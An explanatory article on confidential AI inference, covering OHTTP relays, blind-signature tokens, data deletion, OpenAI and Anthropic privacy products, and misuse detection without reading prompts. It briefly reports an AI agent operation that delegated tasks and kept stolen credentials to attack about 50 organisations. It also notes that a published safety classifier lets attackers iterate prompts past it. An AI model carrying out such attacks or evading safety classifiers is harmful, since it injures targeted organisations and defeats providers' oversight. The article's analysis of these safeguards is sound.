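An attacker who has altered one server among thousands still needs the target's requests to reach it. If the provider knows who sent each request, a dishonest insider can direct only a journalist's prompts to the altered server. Apple, Google and Meta try to prevent this with relays that other companies run.

With Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a standard for such relays, a request travels as follows:

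1. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only a TEE can read it, then encrypts the whole request again for the provider's gateway.
2. The device sends the request to the relay, which sees the device's IP address but can't read the request.
3. The relay forwards the request from its own address.
4. The gateway removes the outer encryption and passes the encrypted prompt to a server, without learning the device's IP address.

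The sender's identity is visible to the relay and the request's destination is visible to the gateway, so the two operators could link a user to a destination only by working together. Apple uses Cloudflare and Fastly as its relays.

The provider also has to confirm that a request comes from a legitimate user without learning which one. Apple does this with blind signatures. The device chooses a random token m and a second random number r, and sends the provider

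m·rᵉ mod n

where n and e form the provider's public key. After checking the account, the provider signs this value with its private key d, which gives mᵈ·r mod n. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

In a toy version, n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The provider receives 7 and returns 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get the signature 14, which it later presents with the token 5. The provider can confirm that 14³ mod 33 = 5, but it can't tell which account the token and signature came from because it has never seen either number before.

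A relay makes an altered server less useful to an attacker, but some prompts still reach that server. Suppose an attacker controls one of 10,000 servers, and a user sends 20 requests a day that the gateway assigns at random. Over a year, the attacker would see an average of 0.73 of the user's 7,300 requests. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

An attacker who could direct that user's traffic would see all 7,300 requests. Even one request can be damaging if it includes a long document or the whole conversation so far, and the text may contain the name that the relay was hiding.

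Small mistakes can also defeat the anonymity a relay provides. Trail of Bits found that a malicious Meta server could have given each user a different gateway key, and the gateway could then have identified users by which key decrypted their requests. Apple publishes its gateway keys in a transparency log so that outsiders can check that everyone gets the same ones.

Relays do less to hide the identity of business customers. Cohere uses OHTTP to keep prompts secret from its load balancer, but each vault serves one customer, so the operator knows whose requests it handles. Someone at the cloud company who wanted that customer's prompts would know which machine to alter. Tinfoil sees the source IP address, time and token counts of each request.

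*Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) proposes an open standard that would make commercial inference anonymous, including by protecting customers from being identified through their payments. The standard comes from Confident Security, which runs a platform based on it. It appears to be unrelated to the similarly named *OpenPcc* prototype.

### Servers that keep no data

A provider can't hand over prompts that its servers have deleted. Mortensen cites the case of a judge who ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Apple's servers delete a user's data after sending the answer. They also create new disk encryption keys at every restart and don't save the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

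*OpenPcc* argues that a server should also erase each request's key-value cache before sending the answer, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from such caches. Some services keep the cache to save time. Tinfoil keeps it in protected GPU memory, typically for only minutes if nobody reuses it. It separates customers with a secret held by each customer's software, which should prevent them from guessing each other's prompts. OpenAI may keep an encrypted cache on a GPU machine's local storage for up to 24 hours, even for customers with "zero data retention".

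Deleting old data doesn't protect future prompts, since a court could order a provider to install software that records them. Tinfoil relies on its public log to expose such software, but the log helps users only if someone notices the entry and works out what changed.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI is testing a confidential inference service, Private Inference, that isn't yet generally available. It introduced the service at its developer event on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service uses attested hardware and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has set no date. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, says that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers or the price.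 Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how well users can verify the software, or whether the system also protects OpenAI's weights.

Anthropic's confidential inference is still at the research stage. In the 2025 design, the server running the trusted loader proves which software it is running to a key server, not to the user. This is probably why *OpenPcc* does not credit the design with remote attestation. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. Those parties could refuse to release keys to software they had not approved. The design relies on cloud companies to secure the building and the hypervisor, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

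Anthropic does offer a product that gives customers control over stored records. In June 2026 it announced that it would keep business customers' prompts and responses for 30 days when they used its most capable models, and customers objected. On 23 November it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves those records to cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. This limits who can read the records afterwards, whereas Private Inference is meant to protect prompts while the model is processing them. Anthropic has not presented Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as confidential inference.

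A December 2025 forecast gave about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch confidential inference services by mid-2027. As of early December 2026, neither has launched one for general use. OpenAI's pilot makes a launch by that date look likely, but Anthropic has announced no such product and has about seven months left.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

A provider that can't read prompts also can't review them for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack. Checking each request separately isn't always enough, because individual requests in a larger operation can look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

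In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that privacy technology can support safety checks without routine human access to prompts. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

Providers can run a classifier, a model that recognises prohibited content, inside the TEE. Meta uses one in a separate TEE to check message summaries. Anthropic has suggested that its loader could reject any request that a safety classifier has not signed. If the classifier only blocks requests or answers, the provider's staff don't have to receive any information about them, but they also don't see the classifier's mistakes. Publishing the classifier lets users verify it, but it also lets attackers test prompts on their own copy until one gets through.

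Some systems also send the operator limited information about possible misuse. When safeguards in Tinfoil Chat flag a conversation, Tinfoil receives a violation flag and a conversation ID linked to the user's account, but the text and the type of violation stay inside the confidential hardware. OpenAI receives more detail from its Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees the category and severity of an alert but not the customer's text.

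Even a one-bit signal can reveal a lot, depending on the rule that produces it. If a provider changed the rule from detecting weapons to detecting mentions of a trade union, one bit per conversation would be enough to identify likely supporters. Attestation can expose such a change if the measurement covers the rule and someone reviews each new version.

Providers also have trouble acting on a flag when they can see only its category and severity. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations involves serious misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Ten million conversations would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Staff who could read the conversations could separate the correct flags from the false ones. Without that access, a provider has to ignore many alerts, risk punishing innocent customers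 or ask customers for more information. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI's preview gave few details about false positives, beyond saying that customers could share data when they appeal.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia notes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must also keep information about earlier requests to detect misuse across several of them, and that zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. Anthropic's new system relies on records in the customer's storage. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic software run by the cloud service scans these records and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the related data. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains that the customer's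 security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back.

This should work well when a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works much less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the customer then reviews the evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic would have only the alert and its metadata to compare with the customer's account of what happened.

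Even if the customer holds the keys, the scanning software has to decrypt the records in memory. Unless the software runs in an attested TEE, the customer depends on its operator to keep everyone else out of that memory.

Current policies also contain exceptions that depend on human review. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them and report them as the law requires. For some models, it can also put a customer under "Safety Retention" after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. A service that promises to hide prompts from its own staff would have to drop these exceptions or build a way for selected content to leave the TEE.

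Account-level controls avoid this problem by checking who the customer is. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals and reserves the most permissive model for authorised testing. A provider can also limit how many requests an account makes or investigate a sudden rise in token use. The provider doesn't need to read prompts to do any of this, but it does need to collect more information about customers. These controls also can't reliably stop someone using a stolen account, a kind of misuse Anthropic has already seen, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

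Identity checks also conflict with relays that hide the sender. As a compromise, Apple includes 8 bits of fraud-related information when it issues tokens, and processes those bits only inside the TEE. Apple doesn't disclose what the bits mean. Eight bits can divide users into 256 groups, so a million users spread evenly among them would each share a value with about 3,900 others.

Tinfoil doesn't moderate requests to its API. This policy is easier to defend for open models, because an attacker could download the same model and run it without monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed, so if they stopped monitoring, they would give up a check that attackers can't avoid by running the model themselves.
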